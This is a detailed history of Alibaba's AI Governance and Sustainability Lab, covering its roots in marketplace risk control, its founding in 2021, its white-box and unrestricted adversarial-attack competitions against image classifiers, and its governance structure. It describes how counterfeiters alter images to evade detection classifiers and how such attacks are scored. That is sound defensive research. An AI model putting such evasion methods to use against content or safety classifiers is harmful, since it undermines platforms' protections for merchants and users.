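# Alibaba's AI Governance and Sustainability Lab (AAIG): founding, place in Alibaba Group, and development

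## Alibaba's security and risk-control work before the lab, and Xue Hui

The AI Governance and Sustainability Lab (AAIG, 人工智能治理与可持续发展实验室) is a research laboratory inside Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. Alibaba announced it in July 2021. Its staff work on AI that recognises fraud, counterfeits and banned content, and on making AI models harder to fool or misuse.

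Alibaba's security teams were doing much of this work years before the lab existed. Taobao, Tmall, AliExpress and the group's other marketplaces sell goods from a vast number of independent sellers. *Alibaba Building Advanced Intellectual Property Governance for E-Commerce Marketplaces* (Chen, Cheah and colleagues, 2025) describes that scale as a double-edged sword because it attracts counterfeiters as well as honest merchants. By 2016 the fakes threatened the company itself, and *Alibaba Says Its Future Depends On Fighting Counterfeiters* (Rao, 2016) reported a backlash over them. Later that year, police in Zhejiang province used Alibaba's data to stop 417 counterfeiting groups and goods worth 1.43 billion yuan (about $205 million), according to TechNode's *This is how Alibaba is using big data to fight fakes* (2016). A reporter for Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site, saw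 about 30 shelving units of seized fakes in a company storeroom, from handbags to laundry detergent, and reported that Alibaba gave police nearly 1,200 tip-offs in 2016.

Besides problems with sellers, Alibaba has to deal with the pictures, messages and live video that people post on its platforms, for which the state holds it accountable. In February 2018 a Chinese regulator criticised Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu for inadequate moderation of "harmful" information, as recorded in WILMap's *Chinese regulator warns major internet companies about inadequate moderation of obscene content* (2018).

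### How risk control works

Risk control means detecting and stopping harmful accounts, goods, payments or content on a platform, mostly with automated classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. In outline, a classifier scores each item, image or message for how likely it is to break a rule. A fixed rule removes anything with a very high score, anything with a very low score goes through, and a human reviewer decides the cases in between.

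The classifier saves labour only if it leaves few pictures undecided. Alibaba began using AI to find pornography in 2015, according to China Daily's *AI taking center stage in the fight against online pornography*. Wei Shi, an algorithm engineer in Alibaba's security department, the group-level organisation that protects its platforms, told China Daily that one person can check about 10,000 pictures a day, so checking 400 million in a day would take 40,000 people. The classifier left only 200,000 undecided, or one in 2,000, which 20 people could check. Wei's figures do not include the classifier's error rate on the other 399.8 million.

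To train the system, the department collected more than 13 million pornographic images from about 2,000 websites. For sound, the program converts speech to text, checks the text against tens of thousands of banned terms, and separately checks the audio for suspect noises, a department representative said in Sixth Tone's *Aural Sex*. Live video has to be checked during the broadcast, because a later check is of little use. During the Double 11 shopping festival, the security team ran pornography detection and recognition of sensitive faces on thousands of simultaneous streams, according to Alibaba Cloud Infrastructure's *AI-Powered Real-Time Content Risk Monitoring for Alibaba Live Streaming during Double 11*.

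Alibaba also turned this work into a product called Green Net (绿网), an AI service for recognising risky content that it uses inside the group and sells to other companies. A unit called the Turing Lab demonstrated Green Net at IJCAI 2019, a large AI conference, along with facial recognition and a system called IP Brain, according to Youku Technology's *Alibaba Showcases AI Innovations in Entertainment and Security at IJCAI 2019*. By Alibaba's own count, Green Net had more than 200 uses inside and outside the group and had served over 10,000 business customers by the time the company announced AAIG, the brokerage site uSMART reported in *阿裏(09988.HK)成立人工智能治理與可持續發展實驗室*.

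Other Alibaba security labs did quite different work from the Turing Lab. *Zheng Min*, an RSA Conference speaker biography, places Zheng in Alibaba's Orion Security Lab and lists research on malware, smartphone security and risk control. Alibaba and Zhejiang University set up a laboratory for the security of connected devices in 2017 and another for cyberspace security in May 2018, according to the university's *Alibaba joins ZJU in establishing cyberspace security laboratory* (2018).

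### Why offenders led to adversarial examples

When a classifier removes a listing, the seller learns something about how it works and can crop the photograph, blur the logo or reword the title before uploading the listing again. Clothing copiers do something similar at the design stage. Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How Attribute‑Specific Embedding Networks Revolutionize Fashion Copyright Protection* explains that they change the length, collar or sleeves of an original dress and keep the rest. WIPR's *Alibaba adapts to the age of AI fakes* (2025) reports that counterfeiters now use AI to keep their listings from being detected.

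Such a seller is looking for what machine-learning researchers call an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model makes a mistake. If f(x) is the label that a model gives to an image x, the attacker wants a change δ that alters no pixel by more than some limit ε and for which f(x + δ) differs from f(x). Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when inputs are altered or differ from its training data.

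The seller searches for δ by trial and error. A researcher can run the same search with an algorithm, find the weak spots first and train the model on them, so a security team has a practical reason to study attacks on its own classifiers. This only loosely matches the textbook definition, however, because a counterfeiter doesn't need to keep δ imperceptible. The seller can change the picture far more than a limit on each pixel would allow, as long as it still sells the handbag.

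Xue Hui's publications fit this account. They include *AdvKnn* (2019), on attacks against classifiers that label an input by its nearest stored examples. The 2020 papers include *Learning to Characterize Adversarial Subspaces*, *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training* and *GAP++*, which covers generating adversarial examples meant to produce a chosen wrong answer. Xue's publications from those two years also cover video retrieval and a smart fire alarm, so adversarial examples were one of several lines of research.

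### Logos, copied dresses and faked faces

The papers closest to the marketplace concern brands. Steven Hoi of Singapore Management University visited Alibaba in the summer of 2015. For *LOGO-Net*, Hoi, Wu and colleagues (2015) gathered 73,414 product images from Taobao and AliExpress, with 130,608 logos marked by hand. Xue was one of the Alibaba co-authors. The most accurate detector they tried took 27 seconds per image and reached a mean average precision of 69.9 out of 100, a measure of how well it both found and identified logos. A faster variant took about one second and scored 65.8.

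*The Open Brands Dataset* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2020), which Xue also co-wrote, describes a collection about twenty times larger. It has 1,437,812 images with brands and 50,000 without, drawn from Alibaba's marketplaces, search engines and photographs in customers' reviews. The images contain 3.1 million marked instances of 1,216 logos. The number of brands is given as 559 in the abstract and 599 in a table. The logos are hard to detect partly because they are small. On average, one covers 1.2% of the picture, against about 20% for an object in Pascal VOC, a standard test set for object detection. Many detectors also need a separate set of filters for each category, which is impractical with millions of brands, and the list of brands keeps changing with the market.

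One part of their network, Brand Net, finds anything that resembles a brand mark, without identifying the brand. A second part turns each region found into a list of 4,096 numbers, which the system matches to the closest entry in an index of known logos. In principle, adding a brand therefore requires new index entries but no new filters. Brand Net scored 66.4, compared with 62.9 for Faster R-CNN, the strongest rival, using the same underlying network. It was also faster, processing 6.2 images a second compared with 3.5. Most of the gain in score came from a component that estimates the outline of the logo, which helps with rotated or half-hidden logos. On a smaller network, this component raised Brand Net's score from 56.7 to 60.4, compared with 56.4 for Faster R-CNN.

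These scores measure whether a system can find and name a logo. A good counterfeit carries the right logo, so the marketplace still has to work out whether the seller is allowed to sell that brand. Jin and colleagues include look-alikes of Chanel and Gucci marks in their examples but give no separate score for them. The Global Times reported that a platform from Alibaba's Turing Lab could tell genuine from counterfeit luxury logos in 30 to 50 milliseconds, using a database of more than a million logos. There is no public information on whether the platform ran on Brand Net.

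Copied designs carry no logo. In *Which Is Plagiarism*, Lang, He and colleagues (2020) observe that a copier usually alters one region of a garment to get past conventional image search. Their network, PS-Net, marks fixed points on each garment to compare two items region by region. They also built a dataset of plagiarised clothes to test PS-Net, and report that it did better there than methods that match whole garments.

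A sister paper, *Fine-Grained Fashion Similarity Learning by Attribute-Specific Embedding Network* (Ma, Dong and colleagues, 2020), shows how much a comparison of whole garments can miss. Its model takes a photograph and one attribute, such as the neckline, and finds other garments with the same kind of neckline. Over eight attributes, a network with a single general measure of similarity had an average precision of 38.52, compared with 53.52 for the best earlier method for single attributes and 61.02 for the new one. A matching type of neckline is far from enough to show plagiarism, but a search for copies has to be able to detect it.

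Of these papers, *Sharp Multiple Instance Learning for DeepFake Video Detection* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2020) goes furthest in addressing evasion. It deals with videos in which a forger has replaced only some of the faces. Detectors at the time mostly scored single frames. Averaging those scores can hide a few fake frames among many real ones, while relying on the highest score means that one wrongly scored frame can get a real video flagged as fake.

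Multiple instance learning avoids this problem by treating the video as a bag of faces and requiring a label only for the bag, which counts as fake if at least one face is. In the traditional form, if pⱼ is the probability that face j is fake, the probability that the video is fake is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_M). During training, the correction for each face shrinks with the factors (1 − p) of the others. Once the model gives one fake face a probability of 99%, the other faces therefore receive about a hundredth of the correction they otherwise would, and the model learns little from them.

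Li and colleagues replaced the formula with p = 1 / (1 + ∏(1/pⱼ − 1)^αⱼ), where the network learns the weight αⱼ for each face and the weights add up to one. If three faces score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, an exponent of 1 for each gives the video a score of 0.1, and it passes as real. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it scores about 0.79. A further version, S-MIL-T, also compares neighbouring frames, because altering frames one at a time leaves jitter between them.

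No existing test set had both videos that mixed real and fake frames and a label for every frame, so the team made one. They sampled 20 frames from each fake video and replaced between 1 and 19 of them with real ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the best competing detector in each row.

| Test videos | Best rival | S-MIL-T |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, DeepFakes method | 85.4 | 90.7 |
| Mixed, Face2Face method | 78.2 | 82.5 |
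| Mixed, FaceSwap method | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| Mixed, NeuralTextures method | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| DFDC (some frames left real) | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Celeb-DF (nearly all frames fake) | 99.4 | 98.8 |

S-MIL has an advantage where real and fake frames mix, as the theory predicts, but not on Celeb-DF. It only ties on DFDC, a public dataset that also contains untouched frames. Some of its lead on the team's own dataset may come from training, because the team swapped real frames into a quarter of the fake material for S-MIL and the paper does not describe doing the same for the other methods.

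### What is known of Xue Hui

Xue Hui (薛晖) co-authored all these papers, listed as Hui Xue. The logo, deepfake and fashion-similarity papers give the Alibaba affiliation only as "Alibaba Group", sometimes with a city or country. The clearest link to the security department is Alibaba Cloud Developer's article, which credits the fashion-similarity work to "Alibaba Security" and Zhejiang University.

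Searches in Chinese and English found no page giving Xue's post or job title, either in the security department or at AAIG, so the available evidence comes from publication records. Xue was at Alibaba by 2015, when the LOGO-Net paper gave an address in Hangzhou. The same e-mail address appears in that paper and in the fashion-similarity paper five years later. The computer-science bibliography dblp's *Hui Xue 0001* places Xue at Alibaba Group in Beijing and keeps the record separate from those of at least six people with the same name. The CSAuthors page *Hui Xue* lists at least 102 papers between 2018 and 2025, including one from 2018, five from 2019 and thirteen from 2020, the year before AAIG was founded.

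Xue is listed last on the Open Brands and copied-fashion papers. In computer science, the last author is often the senior member of a group, so Xue may well have led one. This is only a custom, though, and the deepfake paper lists another Alibaba author, Quan Lu, last.

The only person with a documented title at AAIG is Zhao Li, not Xue Hui. *互联网数据挖掘实验室*, a page from AZFT, Alibaba's joint research institute with Zhejiang University, lists Zhao Li as AAIG's "chief scientist", specializing in adversarial problems in e-commerce ranking and recommendation. The page does not identify who ran AAIG.

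## The founding in July 2021 and the stated mission

Alibaba announced AAIG on 13 July 2021. AASTOCKS, a Hong Kong financial news service, reported the announcement that day in a Chinese item that uSMART reposted. *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory*, a notice on the AI news site Synced, gives the same date. The Chinese item is more detailed and reads like a condensed press release, so its wording is probably close to Alibaba's own.

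The lab may have been active before then. Synced reported that AAIG and Tsinghua University in Beijing had released a benchmark in June for attacks on AI models and defences against them. But Synced was writing in July, and may have applied the new name to work the security department had done a month earlier. Papers from that year make this quite plausible. *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K* (Su, 2021) names "Alibaba Security" as a co-organiser of two competitions that spring. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) still credited the "Alibaba Security group" in October, three months after the announcement. The earliest firm date for AAIG under its own name is therefore 13 July.

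The lab's Chinese name includes "sustainable development" (可持续发展), but Synced and the lab's own GitHub page, Alibaba AAIG, both use the shorter "Alibaba Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory", which fits the initials AAIG.

### The launch figures

The two reports of the launch describe the lab's size and earlier work differently. Synced reports 120 researchers, while the Chinese item reports more than a hundred "high-level algorithm engineers". The numbers are compatible, but the job titles suggest different kinds of lab, because an algorithm engineer at a company like Alibaba often builds and maintains working systems and may publish little or nothing.

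The other, more important difference is that Synced describes the lab's researchers as "tackling over 200 AI applications" inside and outside Alibaba, while the Chinese item gives that figure as the number of uses of Green Net. Synced probably shortened the same announcement and left out the product's name. Alibaba was already demonstrating Green Net in 2019, so the 200 uses and the 10,000 business customers refer to a product that the lab inherited. The customer figure is also cumulative, so it doesn't show how many businesses were using Green Net in July 2021.

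### What "sustainable" meant

According to the Chinese item, AAIG would work on AI that is sustainable (可持續發展), reliable (可靠), trustworthy (可信) and usable (可用). Synced translates 可信 as "credible". The Chinese item does not define any of these terms. In the usual technical sense, a reliable model keeps working when conditions change, including when its inputs are altered. Trustworthy AI is a broader term that also covers fairness, interpretability, privacy and accountability.

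可用, translated here as "usable", can also mean "available", as when engineers say that a service stays up. The rest of the item favours the everyday meaning, because it describes the lab bringing AI into important applications at scale and building systems to identify and assess the risks of core technologies in a way that suits real business settings.

The lab's stated goals are the best guide to what "sustainable" meant. It would build trust mechanisms for the digital economy, punish conduct that harms merchants and users, and protect and encourage innovation, all to promote the "sustained and healthy development of the platform economy" (平臺經濟的持續健康發展). Judging by the item, the lab was meant to sustain a marketplace where honest sellers and buyers have reason to stay, largely through the risk control that Alibaba's security teams already carried out. None of the goals concerned energy, emissions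 or the environmental impact of computing.

Chinese authorities used similar language about platforms that year and acted on it. On 7 February 2021 the State Council's Anti-Monopoly Committee issued antitrust guidelines for the platform economy. On 15 March the Communist Party's Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, called for the platform economy's "well-regulated, healthy and sustained development" (规范健康持续发展). On 10 April the State Administration for Market Regulation fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan, 4% of its 2019 sales in China, for keeping merchants from selling on rival platforms. The regulator also told Alibaba to protect the lawful interests of merchants and consumers and to file compliance reports for three years.

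The launch wording is close to the Commission's but omits "well-regulated". The similarity is weak evidence of a connection, because "sustained and healthy development" is a stock phrase in Chinese economic policy and neither launch report links the lab to the fine or the guidelines. The regulator had punished Alibaba for its own treatment of merchants, whereas the lab's mission was to punish other people who harm merchants and users.

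### The research programme

The Chinese item lists four technologies and two other research topics, but not how the lab would use them. Most of them have fairly obvious uses on a marketplace.

Multimodal analysis combines several kinds of input, such as a listing's photograph, title and price. A blurred monogram on a handbag or a very low price may be innocent on its own, but analyzing both in one model gives better grounds for suspicion than analyzing each in a separate model.

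Adversarial learning, in its most common form, means training a model on attacks. Dong and colleagues call this "arguably the most effective approach" to defending image classifiers. For each training image x with correct label y, an algorithm looks for the permitted change δ that makes the model's error L as large as possible. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to make that worst error small:

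min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The training protects the model only against the kind of change that the inner search covers. It also takes a lot of computation, because every step contains an attack.

A causal network is a diagram, with probabilities attached, in which arrows run from causes to effects. If sellers in one city have more counterfeits removed than sellers elsewhere, an ordinary classifier may treat a seller's location there as a sign of counterfeiting. A causal model can represent the possibility that the city just has more sellers in a heavily counterfeited trade, in which case moving an honest shop there would not make its goods more likely to be fake. The data alone rarely determine which way the arrows run, and the model's conclusions depend on how accurate the diagram is.

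In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn at once, and each changes the conditions the others face. This resembles the contest between a platform and its fraudsters, who change tactics when the rules change. Simulating both sides could show which rules hold up, although a simulated fraudster may behave quite differently from a real one.

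Fairness and interpretability concern the people the system judges. If a classifier wrongly removes 1% of honest listings from established shops and 3% from new ones, its overall accuracy can still be high even though new sellers' honest listings are removed at three times the rate. Interpretability researchers try to show what led a model to its answer. Merchants need that information to contest a removal, but counterfeiters can also use it to avoid detection.

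### The white-box competition and the benchmark

In 2021, Alibaba had more to show on adversarial learning than on any of the other topics. Its security department ran two online competitions with Tsinghua and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign for a workshop at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Submissions opened on 22 January, almost six months before the lab's announcement. Su's call offered $100,000 in prizes and gave the top 20 teams a fast track into Alibaba Security's campus recruitment. Xue Hui co-wrote the reports on both competitions. Huanqiu (2023), a Chinese news site, later identified Xue as a researcher in the security department and a member of the technology ethics committee.

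In the first competition, teams attacked models trained to resist attack. The contest was white-box, meaning that attackers had access to the model itself. A counterfeiter lacks this access, but a defender can use it to estimate the worst case. Dong and colleagues worried that researchers often test their own defences too gently, and that many defences had failed under stronger attacks soon after publication.

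The first round used 15 models, 13 for CIFAR-10 (a set of tiny pictures in ten classes) and two for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The best 100 teams then attacked another 15 models, which the organisers kept secret so that nobody could tailor an attack to them. In the final, 20 teams' attacks ran on the same secret models with 10,000 images from each collection. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the organisers capped the computation per image.

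An entry's score was the average percentage of images that the models mislabelled, including those they would have mislabelled without the attack. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), which presents the winning team's method, gives figures for one defended CIFAR-10 model that mislabels about 10.5% of unaltered images. A final score near 51 therefore overstates how many errors the attack caused.

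More than 1,600 teams took part and sent in over 2,500 submissions. The organisers considered about 100 of these high-quality. The winner scored 51.104 and the sixth-placed team 50.887. The third-placed team offered a likely reason for the narrow gap. In its tests, about half the images were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible, which left roughly a tenth for the teams to compete over.

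The winning method's results support the same conclusion. AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, reduced the accuracy of the model just mentioned to 62.80%. The winners' method reduced it to 62.70% with less than a tenth of the forward passes through the network. The new method mainly saved computation, which is useful to anyone with many models to check. The small difference in accuracy also gives some reassurance that AutoAttack had not missed much on these defences.

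After the competition, Dong and colleagues set up a public benchmark with several standard attacks and the five best from the contest, where users could upload their own attacks and defences. This is probably the benchmark that Synced dates to June, since the partners and purpose match, but neither source confirms that they are the same. Synced calls the June release the "first AI offense-defense benchmark platform". *Trustworthy AI* (2021), a survey from the month of the lab's launch, already lists RobustBench, a platform that tests defended models with AutoAttack. Synced's claim can be true only if it means the first platform to accept attacks as well as defences.

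*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) presented a larger successor, ARES-Bench, which compares 55 ImageNet models and plots their robustness curves. It also covers images that differ from the training data but haven't been altered by an attack.

### Attacks without a limit on the pixels

The second competition was closer to conditions in the marketplace. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) set out its rules in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*. Teams could alter a picture as much as they liked, provided that people still saw the same object in it, but they had no access to the models they were trying to fool. A Taobao seller trying to get past Alibaba's classifiers is in much the same position, although the seller can learn from each removal. The competition used ordinary ImageNet photographs, so its results do not measure the error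 rate of Alibaba's own classifiers.

The organisers chose 15,000 images that the target models had labelled correctly and used 5,000 in each of three rounds. In the first two rounds, a program scored each team by multiplying the share of its images that fooled the models by two measures of picture quality, one for how natural the whole set looked and one for how close each picture stayed to its original. This meant a team could not win by turning every picture into noise.

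In the final, five human annotators compared each altered picture with the original and voted on whether its meaning had survived. A picture scored points only if it kept its meaning and fooled the model. Its score was then its average quality mark out of five, divided by five. The maximum total was 5,000.

| Team | Fooled the models, round 1 (%) | Fooled the models, round 2 (%) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
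| AdvRandom | 86.96 | 82.76 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 46.08 | 76.04 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 92.78 | 76.6 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 95.14 | 80.0 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 78.26 | 80.0 | 1,805 |

The number of entrants is uncertain. Chen and colleagues count 3,007 submissions from around one hundred teams, but *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), the winners' paper, reports first place out of 1,559. Perhaps 1,559 teams registered and about a hundred submitted entries. If so, the 1,600 teams in the white-box contest may also include many that only signed up.

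Chen and colleagues concluded that winning depends on picture quality and the ability to work on unfamiliar models, as well as on how often the attacks fool the models. Advers supports this, since it had the highest success rate in the first round but came fourth in the final. Their other example is less convincing. They attribute GoodAdv's second place to the good visual quality of its pictures, but the winners reported an average quality of 2.85 out of 5 for their own pictures and 2.3 for GoodAdv's. By the organisers' formula, GoodAdv must then have fooled the final model on about 92% of the images, compared with about 78% for AdvRandom. These figures suggest that GoodAdv came second because its attacks succeeded more often, despite its lower picture quality.

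## Where the lab sits in Alibaba Group

The competitions, the benchmark and Green Net all link AAIG to Alibaba's security department, so the lab was most likely a unit of that department or a new name for some of its researchers.

### From the security department to the chief executive

The security department appears to have answered to the chief risk officer, a post that Zheng Junfang held in 2022. In its pages on responsible consumption, Alibaba's 2022 environmental, social and governance (ESG) report quotes Zheng on the Green Net programme (绿网计划), a public-information project that began in 2020. Under the programme, a shopper who searches Taobao for ivory gets a page about protecting elephants instead of a list of goods. Despite the programme's name, the report does not connect it with the content-recognition service. The programme grew out of a suicide-prevention scheme in which merchants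 who noticed a customer at risk alerted the security department's staff. Quoting Zheng on it suggests that the department answered to the chief risk officer, but does not prove it.

The reporting line above Zheng is much clearer. In 2022 Alibaba set up a risk management committee, its highest decision-making body on risk, directly under the group's chief executive. The chief risk officer chairs it and the chief legal officer is deputy chair. The other members are the chief financial officer, the chief technology officer and the heads of integrity and compliance, public affairs, and public and customer communication.

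The committee meets every month and when something urgent comes up. It identifies the group's main risks, sets a strategy for each and checks that the businesses carry it out. The president of each business has primary responsibility for risk there. A smaller team within the committee decides on data security.

The committee's published chart lists a central risk-management department but not the security department or AAIG. It shows who could act on a warning from the lab, but not whether the lab had a regular way to give one.

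### The technology ethics committee

Alibaba also formed a technology ethics committee in 2022, and its task sounds closer to the lab's. Its first head was Cheng Li, the chief technology officer, whose post also gave him a seat on the risk committee. In *Alibaba’s CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*, an interview on the company's news site, Alizila, Cheng said the committee "aims to become a gatekeeper for tech innovation". It was to design an ethical framework for AI, with rules and ways of holding people to account. The committee included seven independent experts in technology, law and philosophy, along with members of DAMO Academy (Alibaba's research division) and of the legal and compliance teams.

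Much of the interview is about fairness between merchants. A recommendation algorithm that ranks products by clicks and sales favours shops that already sell well, so small shops get fewer views and then fewer clicks. As remedies, Cheng described a special section for new products and a model that predicts which new items from small merchants could grow and sends shoppers to them. Cheng also mentioned Alibaba papers on explainable AI and causal models. These topics were also in AAIG's research programme, but Cheng did not mention the lab.

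The only documented personal link between AAIG and the committee that sets the principles is Xue Hui, a committee member who works in the lab's field and is probably a colleague of its researchers. This membership does not make AAIG the committee's research arm.

The committee's six principles have stayed the same in substance, though their English wording has changed. The table compares the Chinese text in the 2023 ESG report with the wording in the interview and on Alibaba's website in 2026.

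| Chinese | English in the interview | English in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 以人为本 | Human-centric | People-centricity |
| 普惠正直 | Inclusiveness and integrity | Inclusion and integrity |
| 隐私保护 | Privacy protection | Privacy protection |
| 安全可靠 | Safety and reliability | Safety and reliability |
| 可信可控 | Trustable and accountable | Trustworthiness and controllability |
| 开放共治 | Openness and collaboration | Open co-governance |

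The fifth row matters most for model safety. Accountability means that someone answers for a system's mistakes, while controllability means that people can steer or stop it. The Chinese term 可控 means "controllable", so the 2026 translation is more accurate.

In January 2023 Alibaba issued rules for ethics reviews of its technology. A year later, according to its ESG report (Alibaba, 2024), the committee's chair, still the chief technology officer, now also led a task group on technology ethics that reported to Alibaba Group's senior managers for sustainability. Each business was to set up its own arrangements for ethics reviews, including detailed rules and the review of individual projects. The reviewers therefore know the projects well, but they work for the business that wants to launch them. The summary of the arrangements does not cover what happens to a project that fails a review.

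### Bodies that are easy to confuse with AAIG

Although AAIG has "sustainability" in its name, Alibaba's *Environmental, Social, and Governance Report* (2022, English edition) does not include it among the bodies that run the group's ESG work. The report describes three such bodies, none of them a research lab. A sustainability committee of the board supervises the strategy, a sustainability steering committee of managers plans and carries it out, and a working group coordinates it with the businesses. Their work includes carbon emissions, working conditions and philanthropy, as well as privacy and technology ethics.

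The AI Governance Center has a name closer to AAIG's. It is part of Alibaba's research institute, and Fu Hongyu heads it. The center studies policy, while AAIG's known work is mostly algorithms, datasets and tests. A paper on how governments should regulate AI is therefore more likely to come from the center, and a paper on how to fool an image classifier is more likely to come from AAIG. The similar names alone are not evidence that the two share staff or a manager.

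The developers of Qwen, Alibaba's family of large language models, are a third group. They train the models and publish many of them for anyone to download. By mid-2024 the open versions ranged from 1.8 billion to 110 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. AAIG has released a guardrail model, which checks a language model's prompts and answers for risk, but that does not mean it decides how Qwen's developers train or release their models.

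### The lab in the ESG reports

The 2022 ESG report covers April 2021 to March 2022, the period in which the lab was founded. Its chapter on trust deals with risk management, technology ethics, privacy and data security, and would be the natural place to introduce AAIG, but it does not name the lab. Alibaba names other labs in its ESG reporting, such as a Taobao accessibility lab dating from 2011, so the omission does not follow from a general practice of leaving out lab names.

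The trust chapter does mention two things that may be connected to the lab. One is a white paper that Alibaba planned to publish in September 2022 with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Its title, *人工智能治理与可持续发展实践白皮书*, is the lab's Chinese name with "white paper on practice" in place of "laboratory". The paper was to describe Alibaba's system for governing AI, including privacy, consumer rights, synthetic media and the safety of self-driving vehicles. AAIG probably contributed to it, given the similar title, although the ESG report does not list the authors.

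The ESG report also links the technology ethics committee to a slogan similar to AAIG's earlier wording. Alibaba wanted technology to develop in a system that is "usable, reliable, trustworthy and controllable" (可用、可靠、可信、可控). In 2021, the AI that AAIG was to work on had been described with three of these words, but with "sustainable" instead of "controllable". Alibaba may have adopted the lab's wording for the whole group, or both may have drawn on the same phrases, since words such as 可信 (trustworthy) and 可控 (controllable) are common in Chinese writing on AI.

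Work close to the lab's origins appears in other chapters under other names. Alibaba credits the automatic removal of suspected counterfeits to an "IP protection technology brain" (知产保护科技大脑). In the year to March 2022, it helped police with 2,802 counterfeiting cases worth 3.557 billion yuan.

In the summary that opens the 2023 report, Alibaba presents its robustness research as part of technology ethics. It had built a system for testing and defending models against new kinds of attack, and had published what it called the industry's first open-source framework for training robust vision models. In the 2024 summary, Alibaba names a framework of this kind, EasyRobust, and adds that it won an open-source science award from the IEEE, the engineers' association. Both summaries credit the work to Alibaba as a whole, although it is the kind of work AAIG and the security department had been doing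 since before 2021.

By then the group was reporting the technical work on attacks and defences under ethics. The task group on technology ethics reported to the sustainability steering committee, which reported to a committee of the board. A different board committee, responsible for compliance and risk, oversaw privacy, data security and network security. A lab that studies attacks on AI could reasonably belong under either ethics or security.

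### The 2023 reorganisation

On 28 March 2023 Alibaba announced the largest reorganisation in its history, which it called "1+6+N". The "1" is a holding company, and the "6" are business groups for cloud computing, Chinese e-commerce (Taobao and Tmall), local services, international commerce, logistics (Cainiao), and media and entertainment. The "N" stands for the remaining companies, including the Freshippo supermarkets and the office software DingTalk. Alibaba wanted to let each business make decisions faster.

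The central security department's classifiers had served marketplaces, video platforms and cloud customers that now belonged to different business groups, so its place in Alibaba became less obvious. Alibaba could keep such a team in the holding company, attach it to the business that used it most, or divide it. In the holding company, AAIG could have worked on problems common to the whole group, including language models. Inside the Taobao and Tmall group, it would have been closer to the sellers and listings where its work began, but further from the developers of Qwen.

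The summaries of the 2023 and 2024 ESG reports do not place AAIG in the new structure. According to these summaries, the holding company kept the three levels of sustainability management. Each business was to set its own ESG goals, and the results became part of its chief executive's yearly appraisal. In 2024 the holding company also required every business to audit its own data and network security at least once a year, and the holding company's internal auditors made separate checks. Responsibility for daily work thus moved towards the businesses, while the holding company still set the rules and carried out some of the inspections.

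The six business groups were still in place in the 2024 report, but the strategy had changed. Alibaba's new chief executive, Wu Yongming, named two priorities for the group: putting users first and being "AI-driven". In March 2024, outside developers and companies were calling the models on Bailian, Alibaba's platform for building AI applications, more than 78 million times a day. Safety research on language models had become more important to the company than in 2021, when the lab worked mostly on images and listings.

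### Who can stop a model

In 2026 Alibaba's website had pages on AI governance, including *Qwen* and *Model Governance*, neither of which names AAIG. *Qwen* introduces the language models and Wan, a family of models that generate images and video, and describes them as "built from the ground up for privacy, reliability, and safe use". *Model Governance* applies the six principles to the whole life of a model and divides the safety work into phases for algorithm design, training, safety evaluation and content generation, followed by guidance on use.

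The most detailed part of *Model Governance* covers what customers may do with Qwen. Alibaba forbids uses that harm minors, invade privacy, promote violence, or deceive or exploit people. It also forbids using Qwen to infer people's emotions at work or in education unless the law permits it, a rule worded much like a ban in the European Union's AI Act. For high-risk decisions in medicine, law or finance, a qualified professional must review the model's output before anyone relies on it.

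Alibaba enforces these rules with automated checks, human reviewers and user reports. It can warn a customer, remove content, limit or suspend an account, or go to court. The page attributes these steps to "the Qwen model", presumably a mistake for the team or company behind it, and does not name any department in charge.

All these powers apply to customers after a model is in use, and they depend on Alibaba running the service. Someone who has downloaded an open version of Qwen can run it on their own computers, where suspending an account has no effect. For open models, the company's strongest safeguard is therefore deciding whether to release them and in what form. *Model Governance* includes a safety evaluation phase but does not identify anyone who can delay or block a model because of the results.

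Cheng's description of the ethics committee as a "gatekeeper" comes closest to suggesting a veto over releases, but Cheng was describing an aim, and by 2024 the businesses were reviewing individual projects. Neither the trust chapter of the 2022 ESG report nor the 2026 governance pages give AAIG any say over releases. Companies often set such powers in internal rules, so AAIG may still have a veto. It could also have influence without one, for instance if developers have to pass its tests before a launch. Evidence of that would have to come from a release procedure or model documentation that names AAIG as the tester and explains what happens when a model fails.

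## How the lab's research changed from 2021 to 2026

Xue Hui's publications are the best available measure of how the lab's research changed. The table counts new papers on two subjects in dblp's record of Xue's work, including papers on attacks. It assigns each paper to a subject based on its title and to the year it first appeared. Papers on models that handle both images and text count under language models.

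| Year | Image robustness | Language-model safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 0 |
| 2022 | 5 | 0 |
| 2023 | 8 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 |
| 2026 (to 23 February) | 0 | 1 |

The change came in 2024, though it was probably less abrupt than it looks in the table. In 2024 journals were still publishing robustness papers from earlier years, and a looser selection rule would have included a 2023 paper on the shortcuts that language models take. Xue also co-wrote a 2022 paper on making BERT, an earlier kind of language model, more robust in Chinese.

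Not all of Xue's papers are AAIG papers. Xue's 2025 list includes one on cutting figures out of video and another on a statistical test of independence. The list also omits the 2025 paper on the language model Oyster-I, which has AAIG's name on its title page.

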